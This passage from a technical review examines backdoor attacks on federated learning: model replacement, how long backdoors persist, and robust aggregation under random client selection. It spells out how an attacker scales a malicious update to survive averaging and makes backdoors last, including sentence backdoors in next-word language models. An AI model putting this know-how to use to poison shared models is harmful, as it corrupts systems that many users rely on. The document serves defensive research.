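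Random selection prevents an attacker from choosing clients according to when their turns will come. If a server worked through its clients in a fixed, public order, malicious updates would be just as rare, but the attacker could take over clients whose turns fall close together near the end of training. The value of this protection is hard to judge from Sun and colleagues' comparison, because their scheduled attacker appears at regular intervals and doesn't choose the best moment. According to *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, experiments in 2025 still used a fixed pool of malicious clients or a fixed frequency.

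### Backdoors that honest clients don't correct

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, unlike in earlier studies, honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. This helps the defence because training on those examples can correct the backdoor. The researchers found that a backdoor was harder to plant when it covered the 7s of more writers. They attributed this both to the correction and to a model of fixed size having less room for a complicated backdoor.

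In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied by choosing inputs so rare that honest clients have none. One of their five tasks repeated the EMNIST setting, with 3,383 clients and 30 per round, but took the attacker's 7s from old Swedish church records. An attacker appeared once every ten rounds, a tenth as often as in Sun and colleagues' clipping test, and the server clipped updates to a norm of 2 instead of 3. The backdoor still worked when the attacker trained within the limit. The limits are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different networks, but the conditions were hardly easier for the attacker.

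Wang and colleagues then gave honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. The attack weakened in all five tasks, although it remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the examples. The protection offered by rounds without the attacker therefore depends on how common the trigger is in honest clients' data. Many people type "my favorite restaurant is", so their phones keep training the model on ordinary ways to finish the sentence, whereas hardly anyone has correctly labelled photographs of a stop sign with a sticker that the attacker designed.

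### What later tests found about clipping and noise

Clipping has worked well against a single burst of enlarged updates, but much less well against repeated attacks. Dao and colleagues tested both. In the single burst, all malicious clients took part in one round and enlarged their updates. In the repeated attacks, the server drew clients at random for 300 rounds, and malicious clients trained on poisoned data whenever they were drawn. The photograph task has 100 clients. The handwriting task has 3,550 clients and draws 30 per round, which is close to Sun and colleagues' setting, but with an average of three attackers per round instead of one. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

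| Attack | Photographs, no defence | Photographs, clipping | Handwriting, no defence | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single burst, enlarged updates | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Repeated, fixed trigger | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Repeated, rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| Repeated, trigger optimised against the model (A3FL) | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |

Clients that get many turns don't need to enlarge their updates, because the effect of ordinary-sized updates can build up. Sun and colleagues had noted that an attacker who expects several turns might find a better strategy than the one they tested.

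Some backdoors also need only small changes to the model. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) uses rare words as triggers and alters only the parameters for those words. Clipping weakened this backdoor only somewhat. The attack still succeeded about 75% of the time with twice as much noise as the model could tolerate without losing accuracy.

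Other studies have found that noise reduces accuracy more than Sun and colleagues reported. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that clipping and noise strong enough to defeat their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy, and *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) describes the same trade-off for a newer attack. When Wang and colleagues added enough noise to resist their rare-input attack, accuracy fell most on correctly labelled examples of the same rare kind, so the noise does the most harm to honest clients with unusual data. Sun and colleagues probably needed less noise because honest clients in their experiment were already working against the backdoor.

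Most of this later evidence comes from experiments with malicious fractions far above the estimates for phones. Dao and colleagues used 10%, and Wang and colleagues used 0.5% to 5% in their runs with random selection. *DOPA* reports success rates of 70% to 100% in most scenarios with a single malicious client that takes part only occasionally, but the malicious fraction this represents depends on the total number of clients. Wang and colleagues came closest to the phone case in a separate test that varied how often an attacker appeared, down to one round in 100, about the rate for a thousand compromised phones among ten million. Rarer attacks took longer to establish the backdoor, but they still succeeded if training continued long enough. However, four of their five tasks used only 10 or 30 clients per round, which gives each malicious update more weight than it would have in a round of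 100 phones.

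## The case that one selection is enough

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that an attacker needs to be selected only once. In their experiments, a single malicious client in a single round gave the shared model a backdoor that worked almost every time, and honest training took many rounds to remove it. The case for random selection relies on most rounds containing only honest updates, as 99 in a hundred do when an attacker controls a thousand of ten million phones. To succeed through the remaining round, the attacker needs one update to be enough to install the backdoor, and needs the backdoor to last until someone uses the model.

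### Why an enlarged update survives averaging

Let $X$ be the backdoored model that the attacker has trained and wants everyone to have. If the malicious client sends the plain difference between $X$ and the current shared model, $X - w_t$, and the server weights all updates equally, the update moves the shared model only $\eta/N_p$ of the way to $X$. In the earlier example, client A wanted to raise a parameter from 0.50 to 0.80. With $\eta = 1$, its update of +0.30 adds 0.10 in a round of three clients, 0.03 in a round of ten and 0.003 in a round of 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the shared model quickly loses such a backdoor unless the server selects the attacker often.

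Model replacement starts from the desired result and works back to the update that would produce it. The attacker wants the next shared model to equal $X$:

$$X = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N_p}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k\Big)$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is the malicious update and the sum covers the honest clients in the round. Solving for $\Delta_a$ gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{N_p}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{N_p}{\eta}(X - w_t)$$

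The attacker can't see the honest updates, so it leaves their sum out of its calculation. This causes little error near convergence, when the honest updates mostly reflect quirks of each client's own data and largely cancel out. In the example, the honest updates of −0.02 and +0.04 add up to 0.02, so with client A's tripled update the parameter overshoots its target by only 0.007. The error is larger early in training, when honest updates are larger and tend to agree. If B and C had sent −0.20 and −0.10, the parameter would have reached only 0.70.

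The factor $N_p/\eta$ cancels the dilution, so in principle the attack works as well in a round of 1,000 clients as in a round of ten. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that plain data poisoning, by contrast, became much weaker as rounds grew, but they don't show the figures. But the malicious update has to grow with the size of the round, which makes it easier to notice or clip.

### One malicious client in one round

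Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The server selected 10 of the 100 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. Only the attacker had photographs with these features. The second task was next-word prediction on Reddit posts. Each of 83,293 users was a client, and the server selected 100 per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a sentence with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

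In the single-shot tests, the researchers placed one malicious client in one round and then continued training for 95 rounds. On both tasks, the backdoor's success rate jumped to almost 100%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. Data poisoning without enlarging the update failed in the same test. One enlarged update could install ten sentence backdoors at once, each with a success rate of at least 90%.

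How long the backdoor lasted depended on the trigger. The striped wall worked better than green paint, perhaps because green cars are closer to the photographs that honest clients hold. Backdoors that used sentences with a common opening, such as "like driving", or a rare final word, such as "Jeep", faded faster. Even the backdoor with both stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

In the image model, the backdoor weakened soon after the attack, then recovered without another malicious update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker trains in small steps to find a backdoored model close to the current one. Honest clients take larger steps, which at first move the shared model away from the backdoor, but the shared model later tends to settle on another version that contains the backdoor. The backdoor in the word model did not weaken in this way. About 94% of that model's parameters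 represent individual words, and each client updates only those for words in its own data, so the parameters for a rare trigger barely change.

The photograph results come from a narrow test. Success was the share of 1,000 images that the model classified as birds, and all 1,000 were rotated and cropped copies of three photographs.

### The odds of getting a turn

The single-shot tests assume that the attacker is selected. In a second set of tests, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the server select clients at random for 100 rounds and averaged the backdoor's success rate over those rounds. On photographs, one malicious client out of 100 using model replacement did as well as 20 using data poisoning. On Reddit data, 8 malicious clients, about 0.01% of the total, reached an average success rate of 50%.

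The paper gives two figures for the number of clients data poisoning needs to match this on Reddit. It is 400 in the introduction and 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,080, in the results section. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 260 times fewer clients, depending on which figure is right.

The Reddit average also depends on luck. The server selects any given client with probability 100/83,293 per round, so the chance that it selects at least one of the 8 during 100 rounds is

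$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{100}{83{,}293}\right)^{8 \times 100} \approx 0.62$$

In nearly two runs out of five, no attacker is ever selected, and in the others the first selection often comes late. Averaged over many runs, even a backdoor that worked perfectly from the first selection and never faded would be present in only about 36% of the rounds. The reported average of 50% therefore probably reflects a lucky draw of clients. This would not be unusual, since a single run has a 38% chance of selecting an attacker in the first 50 rounds. The result shows that so few clients can plant a backdoor, but not that they usually would within 100 rounds.

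Over 1,000 rounds, however, the chance of at least one selection is above 99.9%. Some models keep training after release, so an attacker who was not selected earlier may be selected later.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested whether bad timing by the attacker protects the model, by planting the same sentence backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors planted very early faded quickly because honest updates were still large and overwrote them. Those planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time. An attacker selected only once, at a random round in such a run, therefore has about a 90% chance of being selected after those first 1,000 rounds.

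Part of the disagreement with Sun and colleagues is about what counts as success. For Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attack succeeds if the backdoor works well for even one round. They compare a backdoor to a software vulnerability, which is dangerous even if attackers can't exploit it every time and someone eventually fixes it. That standard makes more sense if people use the model as it trains than if the operator releases a new version only occasionally. At the pace of Google's Japanese keyboard model, about 79 rounds a day, a backdoor that lasts 20 rounds would reach users only if a release fell within a period of about six hours. One that lasts 300 rounds would have almost four days.

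### Whether the server would stop an enlarged update

The main objection to model replacement is that the enlarged update is easy to notice. Dao and colleagues tested several ways of combining updates against a single burst of enlarged updates with a fixed trigger. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| How the server combines updates | Photographs | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4 | 87.6 |
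| Median | 49.8 | 0.7 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 23.3 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 0.6 |
| FoolsGold (less weight for clients with similar updates) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The trimmed mean and norm clipping stopped the attack on both tasks. Without any attack, clipping lowered the handwriting model's ordinary accuracy only from 74.8% to 73.3%. Of the two, only clipping could in principle work alongside secure aggregation.

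Unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who used a single malicious client, Dao and colleagues describe all malicious clients in this test as taking part in the same round. That can't be true for handwriting, where 355 malicious clients would have to fit into a round of 30, so the number of enlarged updates is unclear. That number matters most for Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours. Dao and colleagues say Krum fails on photographs because enlarged malicious updates lie far from the honest ones but close to each other. A single enlarged update would have no others close to it.

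Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a different weakness in Krum. It adopts one client's update without averaging, so the attacker doesn't need to enlarge its update and can submit a backdoored model close to the current one. In a simulated round of 1,000 clients, Krum was very likely to choose the attacker's model even when the attacker controlled a tiny fraction of the clients.

They answer the objection by noting that secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting updates, and that an attacker can train the malicious model to resemble honest ones. But their own test of clipping shows that a single selection is not always enough. With 1,000 clients per round, clipping and added noise, the attack remained effective if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the round, or 50 clients. If 0.01% of all clients are malicious, rounds of that size would include one malicious client about once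 every ten rounds, and practically never 50 at once.

A single selection is therefore enough against a server that averages whatever it receives, but the evidence doesn't show that it is enough against a server that clips updates. Researchers still take the attack seriously. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a defence based on voting, treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its primary threat.

### How long a backdoor has to last

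In the large system of ten million phones, the attacker waits about 100 rounds on average between selections. Suppose each malicious update installs a backdoor that works for $L$ rounds. At any moment, the backdoor works if at least one malicious update arrived in the last $L$ rounds, which has a probability of about $1 - 0.99^L$. With the same thousand phones, the attacker would have a working backdoor 18% of the time if it lasts 20 rounds, 63% if it lasts 100, and 95% if it lasts 300.

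Backdoors fade because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an earlier task once training no longer includes examples of it. The shared model is trained on its main task in every round but on the backdoor only in rounds with a malicious update. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a backdoor that depends on one parameter. Any later honest update that pushes this parameter back may erase the backdoor, and its chance of surviving shrinks with every round.

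Dai and Li (2023), in *Chameleon*, traced the forgetting to particular kinds of data. They replaced the shared model at round 3,000 with one that classified cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The backdoor lasted much longer when they removed the other cars from the honest clients' data, and faded sooner when they removed the birds. Removing any other class made little difference. The honest clients' photographs of cars look like the poisoned ones but carry a different label, so training on them weakens the backdoor. Their photographs of birds carry the label the attacker wants, so training on those helps preserve the backdoor.

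These explanations led to two attacks designed to make backdoors last longer. Neurotoxin keeps the malicious update away from the parameters that honest updates change most. A small share of the parameters usually accounts for most of an honest update's size, so the attacker can place the backdoor among the rest, where later training is less likely to overwrite it. Chameleon moves the network's representations of the poisoned images away from those of their true class and closer to those of the class the attacker wants, so that honest clients' car images conflict with the backdoor less and their bird images reinforce it more.

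### What the longer lifespans depend on

Both studies measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its success rate stays above 50% after the attack. The table gives three of their results.

| Task | Rounds with an attacker | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 10 clients per round | 40 | 17 | 70 | not tested |
| Reddit, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 | not tested |
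| Photographs in 100 classes, 10 clients per round | 150 | 133 | 112 | 661 |

For a striped-wall backdoor on CIFAR-10, Dai and Li report 1,106 rounds for Chameleon and at most 283 for the other attacks they tested.

However, these lifespans were measured after more than one selection. Both groups forced the selection of one malicious client in every round of the attack, and both had the server clip updates. Zhang and colleagues tested no attack shorter than 40 rounds, because the ordinary attack needed that many to reach 100% success on every trigger. In the large system, the server would take about 4,000 rounds to receive 40 malicious updates, and the backdoor would fade in the gaps between them. Zhang and colleagues tested much shorter gaps by selecting the attacker every second round. The ordinary attack's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11, and Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 51.

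Dao and colleagues add that Neurotoxin's experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing, which probably flatters the results.

The size of the model may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters, kept its backdoors much better than their smaller network, and concluded that large models are harder to clean. In one of Dai and Li's tests, a deeper image network lost its backdoors faster. With a threshold of 40%, the ordinary attack's lifespan fell from 215 rounds to 13, Neurotoxin's from 221 to 7, and Chameleon's from 1,120 to 567.

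Some attacks also need several selections before they can start. Neurotoxin uses the model's change in the previous round to predict which parameters honest clients will update next, but a phone selected only once receives only one version of the model. *PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022) comes closer to showing that one selection is enough. Under random selection, its attacker controlled one client among 100 and planted the backdoor with a single enlarged update, which lasted about 10.5 times as long as earlier backdoors on average. But the attacker first watched the model over 20 or 30 selections to learn which parameters change least. At ten clients per round, one client among 100 needs about 200 to 300 rounds to be selected that often. In the large system, the attacker's thousand phones would need 2,000 to 3,000 rounds even if they pooled what they saw.

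The term "single-shot" can obscure such requirements. *Beyond Traditional Threats* adopts a single-shot design on the grounds that random selection seldom picks attackers in several rounds running. Each malicious client sends one enlarged update, but there are 14 malicious clients, each with a different part of the trigger or combination of parts. After 120 further rounds, the attack still succeeded on 99.5% of handwritten digits, 79.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 57.8% of traffic signs. So a backdoor can outlast the average wait in the large system, but planting this one took 14 selections.

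### Lifespans after random selection

Dao and colleagues measured how long the backdoor lasted after their repeated attacks, in which 10% of all clients were malicious and the server drew clients at random. They started from a model that had already converged, after 2,000 rounds without attackers in the case of photographs. Malicious clients poisoned 20 examples in every batch of 64. The attack was followed by 300 honest rounds, and the table shows for how many of these the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% when the server used a plain average. The highest value they could record was 299.

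| Trigger | Photographs | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 263 | 48 |
| Pattern split among clients | 0 | 0 |
| Rare inputs | 0 | 198 |
| Pattern optimised against the model (A3FL) | 299 | 40 |
| Pattern from a trained generator (IBA) | 299 | 299 |

A zero here means that the backdoor never worked well, not that the model forgot it at once. The split pattern never reached 50% on either task, and rare inputs peaked at 50.5% on photographs. By this measure, rare-input backdoors outlasted fixed patterns only on handwriting, although Dao and colleagues conclude that they generally last longer.

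The values of 299 also partly reflect a weakness of the model itself. Attacks such as IBA search for patterns that the model already tends to confuse with the target class. On photographs, these patterns succeeded up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had trained on poisoned data. Training by honest clients can't make the model forget this confusion, because the attacker didn't plant it.

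Text backdoors hardly faded in a separate test by Dao and colleagues, who used model replacement for 200 rounds on the Reddit task and on a task that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The backdoors' success rate stayed above 95% during the attack and for the 200 rounds after it. This fits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' observation that honest clients seldom update the parameters for rare phrases. Again, 10% of the clients were malicious, so the Reddit model received about ten malicious updates per round before the attack stopped.

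### Settings that make models forget sooner

The server's learning rate, $\eta$, affects how fast a backdoor fades. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate lets a fixed-pattern attack take hold faster, because recent updates count for more, but also makes the model forget faster once the attack stops. At $\eta = 0.1$, the backdoor took longer to establish and then lasted longer. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues define the learning rate differently. In the formula used here, their value for the original photograph experiment, on CIFAR-10, is 0.1, which favours persistence. Their value for Reddit is close to 1, so the long-lived sentence backdoors do not depend on a low server learning rate.

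The honest clients' learning rate also has a large effect. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* points out that the original A3FL code sharply lowers this rate when the attack begins. With a constant, higher rate, the backdoor's lifespan fell by up to 79%, although ordinary accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%. Carefully tuning all the honest clients' settings worked better: without any other defence, it cut A3FL's lifespan by 98.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

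The same paper collected settings from published code, and these raise a similar doubt about Neurotoxin's results on CIFAR-10. The honest clients' learning rate peaked near 0.2 at round 500 and fell to 0.0001 by round 2,000. In one of these experiments, the attack ran from round 1,800 to about round 2,050. Honest clients were therefore making very small changes to the model while the researchers measured how long the backdoor survived.

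Neurotoxin and Chameleon also work less well when the attacker's clients train on different data. Dao and colleagues compared malicious clients that shared one dataset, as in the original studies, with malicious clients that each had their own. With separate data, each client picks out different parameters or learns different internal representations, so their updates point in different directions. Together, the updates change more of the network, including more of the parts that honest clients update. The durability gains therefore depended on shared data. This limits an attacker who can only tamper with the data already on each phone, but under the usual threat model the attacker chooses the data on every compromised client and could give them all the same set.

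### Sparse attacks and persistence in 2026

Newer backdoors last even longer in some settings. *HPE* (2026) attacks federated models that learn from unlabelled data. After 100 rounds without malicious clients, its backdoor kept 96.7% of its peak success rate, compared with 61.3% for an earlier method.

*STAIN-FL* (2026) compares continuous poisoning with sparse poisoning, in which malicious updates arrive only occasionally. After the attack stopped, its success rate took 250 rounds to settle below 25% with sparse poisoning, compared with 53 rounds with continuous poisoning. The most persistent case was a sparse attack on a server that used plain averaging, where the success rate did not settle below 20% within 919 rounds.

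This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that backdoors faded sooner when the attacker skipped every second round. But they measured how long the success rate stayed above 50%, and *STAIN-FL* also reports that success rates fall quickly while they are above 40% and then linger at lower levels. Continuous poisoning may produce a stronger backdoor that fades quickly, while sparse poisoning may produce a weaker one that honest training is slow to remove. When there are few attackers, random selection makes every attack sparse. If the result holds with only one malicious update in a hundred rounds, a backdoor could still work on a fifth of inputs several hundred rounds later.

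## The case that random selection weakens the defence

The danger described so far comes from rounds with a single malicious update. In a small system, the main risk is that a round happens to include more attackers than the defence can tolerate. An honest majority among all clients would prevent this if every client took part in every round, but random selection gives the server a new group each time, and attackers can make up a larger share of that group than of all clients.

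### Why a minority of attackers can defeat a robust rule

A robust rule should return something close to the average of the honest updates without knowing which ones are honest. Allouah and colleagues use an exact definition. The server receives $N_p$ updates and sets the rule to tolerate up to $B$ malicious ones, where $B$ is less than half of $N_p$. The rule $A$ is robust if, for every group $S$ of $N_p - B$ updates,

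$$\Big\lVert A(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_{N_p}) - \bar\Delta_S \Big\rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\big\lVert \Delta_k - \bar\Delta_S\big\rVert^2$$

where $\bar\Delta_S$ is the group's average and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the rule. As long as at most $B$ updates are malicious, at least one such group is entirely honest. The result then lies close to that group's average, within a margin that depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another. With $B+1$ malicious updates, every group of that size contains a malicious one, and the guarantee no longer applies.

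When random selection gives attackers a majority in a round, a more sophisticated aggregation rule can't reliably correct for it. Suppose the server receives ten values for one parameter, six near +0.90 and four near +0.03. The right answer is about 0.90 if the four are malicious and about 0.03 if the six are. Any rule that uses only these ten numbers gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Even if attackers are only 10 of 100 clients, the honest majority can't outvote them, because the server receives updates only from the ten clients selected.

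Random selection also undermines a defence against attackers who don't need a majority. These attackers shift each update only slightly, within the normal variation among honest updates, and the shifts add up over many rounds. The usual defence averages each client's updates over time, which reduces the honest variation until the shift stands out. Allouah and colleagues leave this averaging out of their method because a server that samples few clients may select each one too rarely for it to work.

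### How large a sample has to be

Earlier work by Data and Diggavi had assumed that attackers make up less than a third of every round. Allouah and colleagues instead calculate how many clients the server must sample to make a bad round unlikely. Training succeeds in their analysis if, in all $T$ rounds, the number of malicious clients in the sample is at most $B$. They show that this happens with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

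$$N_p \ge \min\left\{N,\ \frac{\ln(T/\epsilon)}{D\!\left(\frac{B}{N_p},\frac{M}{N}\right)}\right\}, \qquad D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

The function $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how surprising it is to find a share $\alpha$ of attackers in a sample when their share of all clients is $\beta$. It is zero when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ and grows as $\alpha$ moves away from $\beta$.

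The chance that a round contains $B$ or more attackers is at most $e^{-N_p D}$, so the chance that this happens in at least one of $T$ rounds is at most $T e^{-N_p D}$. Setting $T e^{-N_p D} \le \epsilon$ and solving for $N_p$ gives the formula. The minimum with $N$ covers the case in which the server selects every client, so selection is not random.

The sample size has a large effect because it appears in the exponent. If 10% of clients are malicious, $D(1/2, 0.1)$ is about 0.51, so each additional client in the sample multiplies the bound on the chance of an attacker majority by about 0.6, and ten more clients divide the bound by about 165. If 20% are malicious, $D(1/2, 0.2)$ is only 0.22, and ten more clients divide the bound by about nine.

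The condition is awkward to use because $N_p$ appears on both sides. Allouah and colleagues therefore derive a threshold that depends only on known quantities:

$$N_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\epsilon)}{D(1/2,\, M/N)} \right\rceil + 2$$

For any sample of at least this size, some tolerance $B$ below half the round's clients satisfies the condition. This threshold is provably close to the best possible. When the number of clients is large, a sample smaller than the threshold by more than a constant factor has a probability greater than $\epsilon$ of including too many attackers in some round.

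### A worked example

For 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, over 500 rounds at 99% confidence, $\ln(4 \times 500/0.01)$ is 12.2. Dividing by 0.511 gives 23.9, and rounding up and adding two gives a threshold of 26 clients per round.

The tolerance comes from trying different values of $B$ in the first formula. For a round of 26, the bound on the chance of ever drawing 11 or more attackers is about 5%, which is too high for 99% confidence. For 12 or more, it is 0.7%. Allouah and colleagues therefore set the rule to tolerate 11 attackers, because with 99% confidence no round contains more.

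Longer training raises the threshold only slightly, to 29 for 1,500 rounds. The bound is also conservative, since the exact hypergeometric formula gives the same confidence with 15 clients per round and a tolerance of seven.

The higher price is in the tolerance itself. Attackers are 10% of all clients, but the rule has to allow for 11 in 26, or 42%. This affects the quality of the model even if no bad round ever occurs. With a good rule such as the trimmed mean, the part of the error that remains however long training continues is proportional to

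$$\frac{B}{N_p}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in a client's training steps, $K$ is the number of steps it takes per round, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' data differ. A server that selected all 150 clients could set the tolerance to 10%. Sampling 26 raises this bound on the error about fourfold.

In the large system of ten million phones, by contrast, with 0.01% of the phones malicious and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is six phones per round, far below the 100 that the server selects. The same condition gives a tolerance of two attackers per round, which is 2% of the phones selected and 200 times the attackers' share of all phones. But discarding the two highest and two lowest of 100 values does little harm to an honest model.

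### Where larger samples stop helping

Beyond the threshold, a larger sample lets the server lower the tolerated share and so reduce the lasting error. Allouah and colleagues give a second threshold, at which this gain levels off:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2 - M/N)^2},\ \frac{3}{M/N}\right\}\ln\frac{4T}{\epsilon}\right\rceil + 2$$

They call this diminishing returns. The table applies both formulas to 1,000 clients, 500 rounds and 99% confidence.

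| Malicious fraction | Smallest sample with a guarantee | Attackers tolerated at that size | Sample at which the gain levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 7 (41%) | 735 |
| 10% | 26 | 11 (42%) | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 27 (47%) | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 69 (48%) | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | 296 (49%) | all 1,000 |

The last column is high at both ends for different reasons. When attackers are almost half of all clients, only a very large sample reliably has an honest majority. When attackers are rare, an honest majority is easy to get, but the tolerated share can come close to the true 5% only if the sample is large enough to keep random variation small. In the worked example, where 10% of clients are malicious, the formula gives a sample size of 369, so the server would have to select all 150 clients to reach this point.

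Allouah and colleagues highlight a case in which 20% of clients are malicious and sampling about a fifth of all clients gives an error within a constant factor of the best possible. At 186 clients per round, the condition still requires the rule to tolerate 34% malicious updates. When more than one eighth of clients are malicious, their proof uses only the fact that the tolerated share is below one half, and so less than four times the true fraction. A server that can select more clients may therefore still gain from doing so.

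### What happened below the threshold

To test the effect of small samples, Allouah and colleagues trained a handwriting model for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. They varied the sample from 1 to 56 clients in steps of five and set the defence to tolerate malicious clients making up just under half of each round's sample. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. The formula gives a minimum of 57, so it again seems conservative.

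The boundary is probably less sharp than this result implies. An exact calculation gives a 61% chance of at least one round above the tolerance with 21 clients, 6% with 26 and 2% with 31.

The experiment also assumed how much damage a bad round would do. In rounds when the attackers stayed within the number the defence tolerates, they reversed the direction of their updates. When they exceeded it, the simulation gave them full control and set every model parameter to zero. This worst case is possible in principle. If a trimmed mean discards the $B$ highest values and $B+1$ attackers send enormous ones, one of those values remains in the average, and nothing limits its size.

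### Limiting the damage from a bad round

Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, accept that attackers will sometimes hold a majority and limit what they can do with it. Their server keeps a running estimate $g_t$ of the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the model the opposite way. In most rounds, the selected clients report only how much their own gradient has changed since the previous model. The server clips these changes before combining them:

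$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t + \mathrm{Agg}\Big(\big\{\mathrm{clip}_{\lambda}(d_k)\big\}_{k\in S_t}\Big), \qquad \lambda = a\,\lVert w_{t+1} - w_t\rVert$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size, $d_k$ is the change in client $k$'s gradient between $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ is a robust aggregation rule. The clipping limit $\lambda$ is $a$ times the distance the model has just moved.

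Clipping changes in the gradient, rather than whole updates, can let the server set a tight limit without altering honest reports. If the gradient varies smoothly, a small move of the model changes an honest client's gradient only a little. Suppose the parameter in the earlier example has just moved by 0.028, and the gradient changes at most twice as fast as the parameter. No honest change exceeds 0.056, so the server can clip at that value. Even if all three selected clients are malicious and each sends 1,000, a median moves the estimate by only 0.056. As training converges, the model moves less in each round, so the limit shrinks too.

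An error in $g_t$ still affects every later step until the server corrects it, so the server replaces the estimate with a small probability $p$ in each round. To do this, it draws a larger group, asks each client for the gradient on all of its data, and uses a robust combination of the results as the new estimate. It doesn't clip in these rounds, so the group must be large enough for attackers to stay within the tolerance even if the server draws all of them. That means more than $2M$ clients, which would be at least 21 when 10 of 100 clients are malicious, and more than 2,000 phones in the large system. The method needs an honest majority only in these occasional rounds. In the others, the guarantee holds even if the only client selected is malicious.

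Malinovsky and colleagues tested this with an attack designed for random selection. Malicious clients behave honestly unless they hold a majority in the round, in which case they all send an update that pulls the model back to its starting point. With 15 honest and 5 malicious clients, and four chosen at random each round, attackers hold a majority in about 3% of rounds. The model was a simple classifier and every client had the same data, which is an easy case for the defence. Without clipping, a median with pre-averaging left the model stuck near its starting point. With clipping, the model converged to the exact optimum for clipping multipliers from 0.01 to 10, though at different speeds. Unlike Allouah and colleagues' simulation, this test shows that occasional rounds with a malicious majority can ruin training through the updates themselves.

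The main objection concerns the fresh starts. If honest clients' data differ, the lasting error in Malinovsky and colleagues' guarantee is proportional to $\zeta^2/p$. They suggest setting $p$ to about the batch size divided by the number of examples per client, to balance the work in the two kinds of round. With 1,000 examples per client and batches of 10, $p$ would be 0.01, and dividing by $p$ makes the error term 100 times larger. Allouah and colleagues criticise the method because this error would be very large when clients have a lot of data. Raising $p$ reduces the error but requires more of the demanding rounds.

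In the final version of the paper, published in 2024, Malinovsky and colleagues add two variants that partly address this. One takes a plain average of the clipped changes in ordinary rounds, which removes the factor $1/p$ from the error if all clients join the fresh starts. The other replaces full gradients with estimates from larger batches, which adds an error from the noise in those batches. For neural networks, where the original technique works poorly, they use another variant based on momentum, but they have no proof for it.

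### Keeping the last contribution of absent clients

Otsuka and colleagues try to ensure that attackers never supply most of the robust rule's inputs. In their method, DeMoA, the server stores one entry for every client and applies the rule to all the entries in each round, including those of clients it did not select. If attackers are 20% of all clients, they supply 20% of the rule's inputs, even in a round where they are most of the clients selected.

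Each entry is a momentum, a running average of the client's gradients. If the server selects each client independently with probability $r$, the entry for client $k$ changes as follows:

$$m_k^t = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha r)\,m_k^{t-1} + \alpha\,\nabla f_k(w_{t-1}) & \text{if client } k \text{ is selected}\\[2pt] (1-\alpha r)\,m_k^{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\mathrm{Agg}(m_1^t,\dots,m_N^t)$$

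Here $\nabla f_k$ is the gradient that client $k$ computes on a batch of its data, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to a new gradient. At a participation rate of 10% and $\alpha = 0.9$, every entry shrinks by 9% per round, so an entry falls to 39% of its original size after ten rounds in which its client does not participate.

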